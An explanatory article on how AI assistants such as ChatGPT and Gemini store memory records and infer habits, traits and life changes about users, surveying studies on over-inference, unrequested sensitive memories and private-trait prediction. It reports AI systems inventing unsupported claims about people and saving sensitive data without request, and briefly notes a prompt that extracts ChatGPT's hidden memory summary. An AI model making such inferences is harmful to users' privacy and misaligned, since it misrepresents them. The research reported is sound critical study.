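# What AI assistants infer about people from stored memories, and how those inferences go wrong

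## What memory records are and what can be inferred from them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Many now keep information about their users between conversations and combine it into general claims, such as that someone runs before work or worries about money. These claims can save people from repeatedly explaining their circumstances. They can also be wrong, or right about something the person never meant to reveal. Some people think assistants should infer as much as helps the user. Critics hold that making these inferences is harmful in itself, whatever its consequences. A middle position accepts the practice as long as the assistant is selective in using what it infers.

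### How records reach the model

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation, one fragment at a time. Developers set the model's internal numbers by training it on a vast amount of writing. Ordinary conversation doesn't change those numbers, so the model itself doesn't retain what a person types. The assistant appears to remember earlier messages in a conversation because the software resends them, or a summary of them, with each new message. All the text the model receives at once is called the prompt, and a new session starts with a fresh prompt. In *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, Sampson and Bogen (2025) compare this short-term memory to sticky notes and long-term memory to a filing cabinet.

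A memory record is a piece of information about a person that is stored for use in later sessions, often as a single line of text such as "is vegetarian" or "has a daughter starting school in September". Some records are saved memories, which are short notes that an assistant such as ChatGPT writes during a conversation, either on request or unprompted. Between conversations, some products also run background synthesis, which combines many records into an updated account of the person.

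A record has no effect until software puts it in the prompt. If the list of records is short, the simplest method is to paste all of it in ahead of every question. A record of a peanut allergy is then in the prompt whether the question is about dinner or tax. If the list is long, the software selects which records to include. It converts each record and the new question into strings of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and pastes in only the closest matches. Because the software compares meanings rather than keywords, a question about where to eat on Friday can retrieve "is vegetarian" even though the two share no words. However, it may miss a relevant record that doesn't resemble the question, such as the allergy when the user asks for help packing for Thailand.

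*Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey by Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), represents a personalized assistant as y = LLM(x, U, M), where x is the current question, U a compact profile of the person, M the store of past interactions and y the answer. The user types x and reads y, while the system adds U and M to the prompt out of the user's sight. The survey also reports that designers tend to make these systems forget a record by suppressing it at retrieval rather than deleting it, because deletion could lose a rarely needed but vital fact, such as an allergy. A record that no longer appears in answers may therefore still be stored.

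Memory records come from chats and the files people upload to them, but developers have also been connecting assistants to other sources. By May 2025 Google was experimenting with letting Gemini draw on a user's search history, and Sampson and Bogen describe shopping assistants that consult past purchases. Mail, calendars and photographs hold even more information. To find out how much, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built a phone app that sent a user's calendar, contacts, current location and only ten photographs to two openly available language models. They modelled the app on what advertising companies could do, but an assistant with the same permissions would have access to the same data. A calendar entry with just a name and the word "Ultrasound" was enough for a model to suggest a pregnancy.

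Wearable sensors also create records of things nobody wrote down. The Looki L1, a body-worn camera that went on sale in August 2025, films short clips when it detects a change in the wearer's surroundings or activity. *Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) describes how generative AI turns the clips into daily summaries and a searchable archive. The archive also includes people who walked past, and the wearer can question it in plain language.

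### Stated facts and inferred attributes

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) separates memory from inference, which people tend to conflate when they talk about assistants. It describes two hops. In the first, the system extracts what a person said about themselves. In the second, it draws conclusions that the person did not state. In the paper's example, a woman named Alice asks for help with a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. She has stated that she wants sick leave and has a manager. From general knowledge of workplaces and of how people write to their superiors, a model can guess her role, how she gets on with her manager, and something about her health. Each guess is an inferred attribute, meaning a claim about a person that the person did not state and the system derived from records.

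Although the distinction between what a person said and what a system inferred is easy to define, it is easily lost when memories are stored. If a system saves "is under pressure at work" as a note beside "has a manager", the two look alike when software later pastes them into a prompt, and nothing in the prompt shows which one Alice said. Luo and colleagues report that newer designs store the raw evidence separately from the conclusions, so that the system can revise a conclusion without losing the evidence for it.

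Inferences also differ in how far they go beyond the evidence. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) sort claims into four grades. A grounded claim restates what the person said, and a reasonable one extends it by a single step of common sense. A stereotype claim fills the gap with what is typical of the person's occupation or group. A fabricated claim has no basis at all. They count the last two as over-inference. Suppose a user mentions being a software engineer, having gone rock climbing, and owning a cat that knocked over the coffee. It is reasonable to infer that the user keeps a pet. But the claim that the user is probably single and enjoys indie rock is over-inference by this definition, even if it happens to be true, because the system had no grounds for it.

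Sun and colleagues gave twelve models three such facts about each of 150 invented people. Over-inferences made up between 35% and 49% of each model's claims. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which their makers have since replaced. The rate depended partly on the task, ranging from 27% to 59% across tasks. One task was to describe the user's apartment, which nobody could do from three facts without making things up.

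### Habits, traits, trajectories and connections

Inferred attributes also differ in kind, and the kinds need different evidence.

To infer that a person has a habit, such as running before work, a system needs repeated, dated records over enough weeks to rule out a passing enthusiasm. Yet systems do infer habits from single records. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues found that a one-off request had been treated as an ongoing pattern of behaviour, and wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time."

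A trait is a lasting disposition, such as being anxious or outgoing. Repeated behavior is not enough to establish one. Everyone worries about something, so the evidence has to come from varied situations and be compared with how other people behave in them. Chat logs are an awkward sample because people turn to an assistant when they have a problem, and a record made up largely of problems could make a calm person look nervous.

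A trajectory is an inference about how a person's life is changing. The change may be gradual, such as losing interest in a career, or a single transition, such as moving from Leeds to Bristol. The system needs dated records from before and after the change, and a way to retire the old ones, or it will keep recommending restaurants in Leeds. Monteiro and colleagues had no category for change when they sorted their inferences. Their categories, taken from older research on user modelling, were identity, psychological traits, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals.

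A connection links records about different people, events or areas of a person's life, such as "he sleeps badly in the weeks when his brother visits". To infer this, the system needs records of both his sleep and the visits, must correctly identify the "Sam" in his calendar as the brother in the chat, and needs enough instances to tell a link from a coincidence. Connections also involve people who never agreed to be included. Of the inferences that Radway and colleagues collected from 465 phone owners, 23.9% concerned "the user or someone close to them", and the model could not determine which.

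### When an inference goes too far

An over-personalised inference is a conclusion about a person that goes beyond the evidence, or beyond what the person would accept the system inferring. Over-personalisation is a broader fault, the use of personal information where it is irrelevant, repetitive or unwelcome, or where it distorts the answer. An assistant that mentions a user's vegetarianism in a reply about car insurance has over-personalised without inferring anything. This example is also cross-domain leakage, the use of a memory from an unrelated area of life. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, divides over-personalisation into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's beliefs or self-image at the expense of accuracy.

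An over-personalised inference may be false. Another participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues had pasted in a job description while applying for the job, and the system mistook a detail in it for a fact about the applicant. Inferences about sensitive matters are fairly often wrong. Participants in the study by Radway and colleagues rated 48.8% of the inferences about them accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate, even though the software had already selected the inferences it scored as most likely to be specific, sensitive and correct.

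An accurate inference may still be intrusive. Monteiro and colleagues' software drew an inference from one participant's ChatGPT history about legal records and gender identity. The participant did not dispute the inference, but objected to the system having worked it out, saying it felt like "a little bit of a violation" given the political climate. In privacy theory, the relevant standard is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's idea that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it.

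In the same study, eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. They were generally comfortable with them, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5. Twenty-two inferences were inaccurate and uncomfortable, and fifteen were uncomfortable even though they were accurate. A system that made no errors would have avoided the twenty-two but still produced the fifteen. The study had few participants, and half the inferences were chosen because the software scored them as sensitive, so these proportions should not be generalized to all users.

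Finally, an inference can be manipulative, meaning that someone draws or uses it to steer a person toward ends that are not their own by using their weaknesses or circumstances. This works better when the inference is true. Sampson and Bogen mention prices based on a guess at what each customer can pay, and paid brand recommendations by assistants.

### Personality from Facebook Likes

Inferring personal traits from stored records did not begin with chatbots. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested how well Facebook Likes predict private attributes. They recruited 58,466 American volunteers, with an average of 170 Likes each, through an app called myPersonality. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each Like, entering 1 if the person had clicked it and 0 if not. They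 then used singular-value decomposition, a standard technique, to reduce the table's 55,814 columns to 100 summary dimensions, or 30 for attributes with data on fewer people. They used regression to predict each attribute from these dimensions and tested the predictions on people whose data had not been used to fit the model.

The model distinguished African Americans from white Americans in 95% of cases, gay men from straight men in 88%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. It was less accurate for women's sexual orientation, at 75%, and for whether a person's parents had separated, at 60%, not far above the 50% expected from chance. Few of the Likes that predicted a trait were obviously related to it. Liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, and fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page.

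Those percentages come from comparing pairs of people. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model picked the right one 88% of the time, which is different from classifying 88% of men correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, so a cut-off low enough to catch most of them would very probably have flagged more straight men than gay ones. Personality was harder to predict. Predicted and measured scores correlated at 0.43 for openness and 0.40 for extraversion, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. As *Toward Psychoinformatics* points out, a correlation of 0.40 means that the two measures share 16% of their variance, which is useful across thousands of people but weak for any one of them. The model also did less well on relationship status and life satisfaction, and Kosinski and colleagues suspected this was because they change over time.

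Two years later, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared a computer's predictions from Facebook Likes with the judgments of people's friends. Their 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire, and some invited friends or relatives to rate them on a 10-item one. The computer's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, while the friends' ratings correlated at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's account, *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or flatmate, 150 for a parent or sibling and 300 for a spouse.

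The comparison slightly favoured the model. Accuracy was measured against people's ratings of themselves, which the researchers had fitted the model to reproduce, whereas the friends had only a short form and their own impressions. Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests, said that if you rate yourself above average on a trait, your friends will guess so 74.5% of the time and the computer 78%. Those figures rest on a rule of thumb that overstates the accuracy of both. If the scores follow a bell curve, the figures are nearer 66% and 69%. Later work has not raised the correlations. One pooled analysis of many studies, which *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises, found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main traits.

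Both experiments used a single kind of record, which Facebook still made public by default in 2013. For each attribute, the researchers first had to find hundreds or thousands of volunteers whose answers they already knew. A language model can make inferences without these volunteers. It will describe someone's temperament in fluent prose from three sentences about them, but it provides no correlation to show how far to trust the description.

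## How language models turn records into general claims about a person

Software produces a general claim about a person by giving a language model some records and instructing it to say in a sentence or two what they have in common. Most systems extract short records from conversations, group those that seem related, have the model generalise from each group, and store the result. They then revise the claim as new records come in and add it to the prompt when it seems relevant to a question. An error can enter at any step, and later steps often fail to remove it.

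### Six records about Hannah

Suppose an assistant holds six records about an invented user, Hannah.

| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| 2–27 March | Asked on eleven weekdays where to get lunch near an office in Leeds |
| 7 April | Asked for help with a resignation letter |
| 12 April | Asked what a one-bedroom flat costs to rent in Bristol |
| 15 April | Asked for dinner recipes for one |
| 20 April | Cancelled a gym membership and asked about a refund |
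| 24 April | Asked how doctors treat her sister's illness |

A model could easily conclude from these records that Hannah buys lunch near her office on working days (a habit), that she is leaving her job and moving from Leeds to Bristol (a transition), and that she is moving to be near her sister, who is ill (a connection between two areas of her life).

The evidence for each conclusion has another plausible explanation. The lunches may belong to a four-week placement that ended in March, in which case Hannah no longer has the habit. The letter may have been for a friend, and Hannah may have asked about rents because that friend is moving to Bristol. The sister may live in Newcastle, and her illness may have nothing to do with where Hannah lives. The gym may have put up its prices, and Hannah may cook for one because her partner works nights.

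Extraction can remove uncertainty too early. If "asked for help with a resignation letter" is shortened to "is resigning", a model that receives only the shorter version can't recover the possibility that the letter was for a friend. Grouping matters just as much, because the model generalises from whichever group of records it receives. The cancelled gym membership looks like part of a move when it is grouped with the letter and the rents, but like a sign that Hannah is low and withdrawing from things when it is grouped with the dinners for one and the sister's illness.

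When the model generalises, it tends to join claims into a story. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Hannah is moving to Bristol and, if she is, a 40% chance that her sister is the reason. The claim that she is moving to Bristol to be near her sick sister then has a 28% chance of being true (0.7 × 0.4), even though it explains more of the records than any other claim about her would. If the software stores that claim as a single line of text, it loses these probabilities.

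In May, Hannah asks again about lunch in Leeds. This should make the system less sure of the move, but a system that only adds records will now hold both the move and the lunches. When she later asks for weekend ideas, it may retrieve the record about Bristol, and the assistant may suggest viewing flats.

### Reflection in a simulated village

The usual procedure for generalising from records comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), which describes a computer game where GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, ran a village of 25 characters. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate memory systems, counts the game's memory system among three foundational designs. Each character had a memory stream, a growing list of plain sentences about what it had done or seen. Each entry included the times it was created and last retrieved.

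The list soon became too long for a prompt, so the software scored each memory and retrieved the highest scorers:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency started at its maximum, and the software multiplied it by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the memory was last retrieved, which halved it in just under six days. The language model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the software stored it, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The software rescaled all three scores to run from 0 to 1, and the researchers weighted them equally by setting every α to 1.

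Recency is measured from the last time a memory was retrieved rather than from the event itself, so a memory that is retrieved often keeps a high recency score. This suits a character who needs to remember a friend's name. In an assistant, the same rule would help a mistaken claim persist, because each use would raise its score for the next retrieval.

With observations alone, the characters could recall events but were bad at drawing conclusions from them. When a student named Klaus Mueller was asked which acquaintance he would most like to spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a neighbour in his college dorm. Klaus ran into Wolfgang more often than anyone else, but they only saw each other in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added a step they called reflection.

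The software began a reflection when the importance ratings of a character's latest events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It gave the model the character's 100 most recent memories and asked for three high-level questions that those memories could answer, such as what topic Klaus was passionate about. It used each question as a search query to gather relevant memories, including older ones and earlier reflections. It then numbered these and asked the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that supported it. One insight was that Klaus was dedicated to his research on gentrification, with memories 1, 2, 8 and 15 as evidence.

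The software stored this insight in the memory stream beside the ordinary observations, with pointers to the memories it cited. When Klaus was asked again whom he would spend an hour with, he now chose Maria, who was also doing research. Because a reflection could cite other reflections, the claims formed a tree, with observations at the bottom and more abstract statements above them.

It takes about 75 chores rated 2 to trigger a reflection, but only 19 events rated 8. An assistant that used the same rule would therefore draw conclusions about Hannah most often in the weeks when her life was least typical.

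To test the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters and had 100 people rank the answers by how believable they were. They then converted the rankings to chess-style ratings. The full system scored 29.89, the version without reflection 26.88, and a version with no memory, planning or reflection 21.21. Human workers who watched a character's life and answered in its voice scored 22.95, though the researchers meant this as a basic standard, not the best people could do.

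Believability is a reasonable goal for a game character like Klaus, because there is no real Klaus to misrepresent. The game also supplied the characters' observations, so those were reliable. Hannah's assistant has only what she happened to type, and its account of her may be believable but false.

Even in the village, the characters embellished what they knew. One, Isabella, knew that a neighbour was standing for mayor and added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Another described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, because the model already associated that name with the book. Isabella's interests also drifted. Other characters kept suggesting ideas for her Valentine's Day party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely turned them down. When later asked if she liked English literature, she said she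 was very interested in it. An assistant could likewise attribute a false interest to a user who politely goes along with its suggestions.

### Claims with their evidence attached

Park and colleagues' software relied on a single model's judgement that a reflection followed from its evidence. *PersonaTree* (Hou, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds checks between the events and the claims drawn from them, and uses three levels. The bottom level holds events, which are dated summaries of under 40 words. The middle level holds patterns in behaviour or circumstances, and the top level holds durable claims about the person.

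The model's instructions list five types of pattern it can record: how often something happens, a change in a trend, a trigger for a reaction, a continuing state, and the strength of a preference. Hannah's lunches would fall under the first type and her move under the second. Claims at the top concern identity, personality, values, principles and "hard boundaries", such as an allergy, which the model may record only on explicit evidence.

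When a new event arrives, the software compares it with existing patterns of a compatible type. The match score is

s = α × similarity + β × support

where similarity measures closeness in meaning, and support runs from −1 to 1 according to another verdict from a language model, on whether the event confirms or contradicts the pattern. The second term is there because closeness in meaning can't separate agreement from disagreement. "Joined a gym" and "cancelled the gym" are about the same thing and point in opposite directions. An event that matches no pattern well enough stays unattached. Between conversations, the software goes back over these leftovers and forms a new pattern only if it finds a group of events that agree. The resignation letter would not become a pattern by itself.

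Each pattern and claim also has a confidence level, which the system updates as follows:

L(new) = L(base) + [L(old) − L(base)] × e^(−λΔt) + ω

L is confidence in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means 50% and evidence can be added or subtracted. The middle term moves confidence back toward its starting level as time Δt passes, at a rate set by λ, and ω is the weight of the new evidence. Suppose the starting level is 0 and confidence in Hannah's lunch habit has reached 2, or 88%. After enough weeks without a lunch question, it halves to 1, or 73%. If she then writes that she now takes sandwiches to work, and the system weights that at −1, confidence drops to 0, or 50%. Confidence in lasting facts can fade more slowly or not at all.

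A pattern can contribute to a durable claim only if it has enough confidence and enough supporting events, spread over a long enough time. When the user asks a question, a model first predicts whether it calls for an event, a pattern or a durable claim. If the question calls for a durable claim, the software can also supply the pattern and events that support the claim, a chain Hou and colleagues call a support path.

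They tested the method on six existing benchmarks, without live users. One of them, KnowMe, asks questions about people's long life histories. When the model Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, the average score out of 100 rose from 43.3 with events alone to 45.9 with patterns added, and to 47.6 with durable claims as well. The gain was largest on questions about complicated motives, where the score rose from 16.2 to 24.3, which is still low. On another benchmark, RealPref, the software scored 78.1 when it presented the evidence as a support path and 75.7 when it used the same stored material as a loose list.

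A support path makes it possible to check an inference, and one of the paper's own examples is weakly supported. A user asks what kind of learning environment would suit them. The stored pattern is a preference for "hands on, discussion based workshops" or learning with peers. The evidence is that the user got a lot out of a live question-and-answer session with a retired football star and found an organised sightseeing tour too rigid. The assistant recommends a workshop with group projects, although neither event involved a workshop and someone who enjoyed the football star's session could still dread group projects.

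*Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires a language model to list the evidence for what it concludes about a user. The method uses search queries and clicks rather than chats, and the main dataset comes from a large Korean online service. One model condenses each day's activity into short memories of what the user was trying to do. A second model reads two weeks of these memories and writes several "personas", or labels for different sides of the same user. Each persona has a few lines of description and a list of the memories that support it. On average, 291 log entries became 83.6 memories and then 4.8 personas.

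Choi and colleagues trained the second model by having it write many candidate sets of personas and rewarding the better ones. A good persona had memories that belonged together and supported its label, and its text added nothing beyond those memories. The reward also discouraged very small or very large groups, and sets that left out too many of the user's memories.

For example, before training, the model grouped seven of one user's memories, which covered warehouse shopping, family plans and simple household jobs, and labeled the user a "practical homemaker and household manager". After training, it kept five of them and wrote "household shopper with frequent Costco use". The second label is less interesting but much easier to defend, because the first adds a social role that the shopping doesn't establish, much like the stereotype claims that Sun and colleagues counted as over-inference.

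GPT-5.1, another language model, scored how well the records supported each persona's wording, from 0 to 1. On the Korean data, the trained model got 0.893. Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1, which their makers have since replaced, got 0.769 and 0.725 using the same instructions without that training. These two larger models scored much higher, at 0.964 and 0.904, on whether the listed memories supported the persona. They had mostly picked relevant records but then written more than those records supported.

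The shorter summary lost little usefulness. Choi and colleagues used the personas to rank more than 44,000 items by how likely each user was to open them in the following week. On average, the top 100 included something the user opened 74% of the time, compared with 66% when they ranked items from the memories. On a shopping dataset, the memories did slightly better, with 79% to the personas' 77%. However, the method treats each period separately, and the researchers leave open how a new persona should change or replace an old one.

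A list of sources helps prevent a model from inventing claims, but it doesn't show which explanation of the records is correct. If Hannah wrote the letter for a friend who is moving to Bristol, a model could cite the same two records for both the true explanation and the false one. Hannah could at least use the list to see which records led to the mistake.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

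OpenAI has built ChatGPT's memory in three stages, and has explained the purpose of each more fully than how it reaches conclusions. It announced the first stage, saved memories, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) and launched it that April. ChatGPT could save a note on request or "pick up details itself". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card.

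In its 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, OpenAI acknowledges the weaknesses of this design, comparing saved memories to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The system needed strong cues to save a memory, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and the notes went out of date.

In the second stage, on 10 April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as the saved notes. OpenAI called the new material "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats". This background synthesis, which OpenAI now calls the first version of "dreaming", did not require users to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. Paying users got it first, and free users got a lighter version in June 2025.

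OpenAI didn't explain at the time what these insights looked like. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of a user's conversations, updated it often and inserted it at the start of every new chat. Willison passed on a prompt that asks ChatGPT to print the summary, under headings that include "Helpful User Insights" and "Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights". If this is right, the model received conclusions drawn from old chats in every new one, whatever the topic. The evidence is indirect, since it relies on ChatGPT to reproduce its own instructions correctly.

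In *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), an Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered about them. The portrait included a wedding ring, though the reporter was no longer married. ChatGPT may have drawn on an old chat that mentioned a spouse and missed the change since, or the image model may have added a ring because many adults wear one. The reporter could not tell from the picture which had happened.

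In June 2026 OpenAI began releasing the third stage, a new version of dreaming that can work without the list of saved notes. Instead, it keeps a written profile, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can still switch back to the old list where OpenAI offers the choice.

The main improvement OpenAI claims is that the system revises memories as time passes. It is supposed to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, so that a later request for takeaway food brings up restaurants near home. The Decoder reports that scores on OpenAI's tests of questions whose answers change over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. Recall of facts about the user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026,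 and the score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which allowed it to extend the system to them.

About a quarter of the answers to time-sensitive questions were still wrong. A trip with a known date is also one of the easier changes to track, because the date shows when the record expires. The system would have no comparable sign that Hannah had decided to stay in Leeds.

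In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, ChatGPT bases a recommendation on a general claim about the user. The company describes a user who likes wildlife photography, needs hotels with strong air conditioning and prefers a quiet dinner to a crowded bar. Asked to plan some free days in Singapore, ChatGPT suggests a wildlife park and a night safari. It also advises against the city's open-air food halls on the first night because the user dislikes "cramped solo seating". ChatGPT presents this dislike as a known fact, whether the user mentioned it in an earlier chat or the system stretched a dislike of crowded bars to cover food halls, and either may have happened.

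According to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of the profile, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details, and that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Neither the announcement nor the help page discloses how often the background process runs, how much evidence it needs before it adds a claim, or how often its inferences are wrong. The published tests measure only whether ChatGPT makes good use of facts and preferences that the user has given it, so a system could score well on them even if it had wrongly inferred that Hannah was leaving her job.

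### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

The best outside evidence on what ChatGPT stores comes from its users' own data files. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analyzes copies that 80 ChatGPT users requested and donated to research. Each donor had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and nearly three-quarters were men. The study covers only saved memories, not the profile that background synthesis produces.

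Sixty-five of the 80 donors had saved memories, 2,050 in total, or about 32 each. The memories came from 1,058 conversations containing 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved about one memory for every eleven messages.

Dash and colleagues found that users had not asked for 96% of the memories. They searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found a request in only 84. Forty of the 65 users never made one. The true share of unrequested memories is probably a little lower, because the search misses requests worded differently, and the phrases the paper lists are English, although 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The Decoder described the original feature as saving only what users told it to, but no plausible correction to the figure would support that.

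The researchers had GPT-4o sort the memories by content and checked samples by hand. It classified 28% as personal data, most often names and details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. The share that legally counts as personal data is likely to be higher, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and a memory attached to an account would usually qualify. GPT-4o's personal data labels matched those of the human checkers only 74% of the time.

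The more troubling memories are the 151, or 7%, that GPT-4o classified as containing data the law treats as especially sensitive, such as health, sexual orientation or political opinion. More than half of the 65 people had at least one, and health was the most common subject. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving such details unless the user explicitly asked. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive matters, which is very unlikely, 67 of these memories would have been saved without a request. By late 2026, OpenAI was warning on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

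GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the memories, and almost every user had at least one such memory. The researchers used a broad scheme from psychology that covers desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs, knowledge, perceptions and the understanding of non-literal speech, so the figure includes memories that aren't especially intimate. Desires, which include ordinary preferences, appeared in 73% of the psychological memories, and emotions in 14%. One memory records that a user hadn't known what a Gantt chart was. Another describes a user as having a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions, which could affect every later answer about work.

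Garimella found a similar mixture in a separate analysis of people's memory files, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* Most of the content was mundane, but a small fraction was not. He argues that this fraction matters more in a memory file than in a chat history, because the file is short, organised and reused in later chats. Someone could get a quick picture of a user's life from the file without searching through years of chats about recipes and homework.

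Dash and colleagues then used GPT-4o to check each memory against what the user had said. It classified 77% as stating or paraphrasing something in the user's history, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as weakly supported, and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. The last two groups total about 185 memories, or nearly three for each person who had any.

That share could be wrong in either direction. ChatGPT may have taken some of the "unsupported" memories from files that users had uploaded and GPT-4o never received. But the history also included memories that ChatGPT had saved earlier, so a false memory could count as support for a later one. The researchers found signs that old memories influence new ones. On average, 70% of a memory's words also appeared in the same conversation and the memories saved from it. When the researchers added memories from past conversations, the overlap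 rose to 84%.

The paper's abstract describes the 84% as the share of memories "directly grounded in user context", but the method measures how many words a memory shares with the chat. A memory can take nearly all its words from a chat and still misrepresent the person. GPT-4o's grades are the better guide, since two researchers checked 50 of them by hand and agreed about 94% of the time.

The doubtful memories come from ordinary requests. One user asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, and ChatGPT saved that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. GPT-4o classified this as a logical inference. Another user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" without the request itself. GPT-4o classified this as weakly supported. Most people who ask for bands like Nirvana probably do like Nirvana, but some are making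 a playlist for a brother's birthday.

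## The view that assistants should infer as much as helps the user

OpenAI, Google and other makers of assistants, as well as researchers on lifelogging (the continuous recording of one's own life), think a guess such as "User likes Nirvana" is worth the risk because it is usually right and makes the next playlist better. They argue that an assistant that never generalises leaves its users to do most of the work.

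### Why an assistant would need to infer anything

The argument starts from how little people put into a request. *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google paper (Venkatachary, 2026), gives the example of people who search for "running shoes". They usually want the brands and styles they already like, but they don't type those in.

Users could spell everything out each time, but that takes effort. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) reports a four-month trial of an AI diary companion called Luke with 40 users. In sessions that returned to old topics, users who wrote longer messages were less satisfied, and the researchers think this is because they had to repeat what Luke had lost. This is only a correlation, and a bad week could explain both the long messages and the low satisfaction. Users said they were repeating themselves, with phrases like "as I mentioned before", in only 62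 of 10,795 messages, though people also repeat themselves without saying so.

Some relevant facts wouldn't occur to the user. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice-president, describes queuing at a tyre shop without knowing the tyre size for his minivan. He says that any chatbot could have found the size, but that Gemini also suggested all-weather tyres because his photos included family road trips to Oklahoma.

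Gemini could have asked, rather than inferred, whether he often drove long distances. For tyres, that one question would have been enough. Asking works less well when a request depends on a dozen small preferences, or on ones the user has never put into words.

### OpenAI's aims and Google's connected apps

OpenAI wants ChatGPT's memory to carry useful context into later chats, help ChatGPT follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. The preferences include implicit ones. For example, someone who lives near San Francisco should get local suggestions without asking.

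To illustrate the first aim, the company shows two answers to the same question. A user asks what to buy so that their underwater camera can set the flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT lists the types of parts involved and tells the user to check that the camera, housing and flash are compatible. With memory, it names the user's Sony camera, housing and two flash models, and recommends a particular trigger. It also warns that probably no single trigger will work fully with both flashes. The second answer is better and could save the user from an expensive mistake.

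But the improvement comes almost entirely from a remembered list of equipment, which is a set of facts, not an inference. The number plate that Gemini found for Woodward in a photograph was also a fact. Many of the most persuasive examples in favour of inference are, like these, examples of good record-keeping. The road trips are a better example of inference, and a wrong guess there would only have led Woodward to glance at some tyres he didn't need.

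Google's version, Personal Intelligence, began as a test for paying American subscribers in January 2026. It draws on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and the connections are off until the user turns them on. The user's data rarely fits in one prompt, so the software retrieves what seems relevant. If the user asks for restaurants near a hotel on an upcoming trip, it looks up the booking, then checks past reservations to work out what the user likes. Google has kept adding sources. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* that in November 2026 Google began connecting Wallet, its app for payment cards and tickets, to the chatbot version of Search, with Drive to follow.

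### Lifelogging from the memex to unprompted reminders

People wanted machines that would remember their lives long before chatbots existed. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush proposed the memex, a desk that would hold a person's books, records and letters on microfilm. The owner would link related items into trails and could follow them again years later. In the early 2000s Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft, tried to build something similar with MyLifeBits, which kept digital copies of his letters, photographs, emails and phone calls. In both systems, the owner still had to decide what to look for.

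Other designers wanted the machine to act before being asked. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to Apple's Knowledge Navigator, a 1987 film about an imaginary assistant that blocks a phone call while its user is concentrating. The paper also cites the computer scientist Mark Weiser, who imagined an alarm clock that offers coffee when its owner is about to wake.

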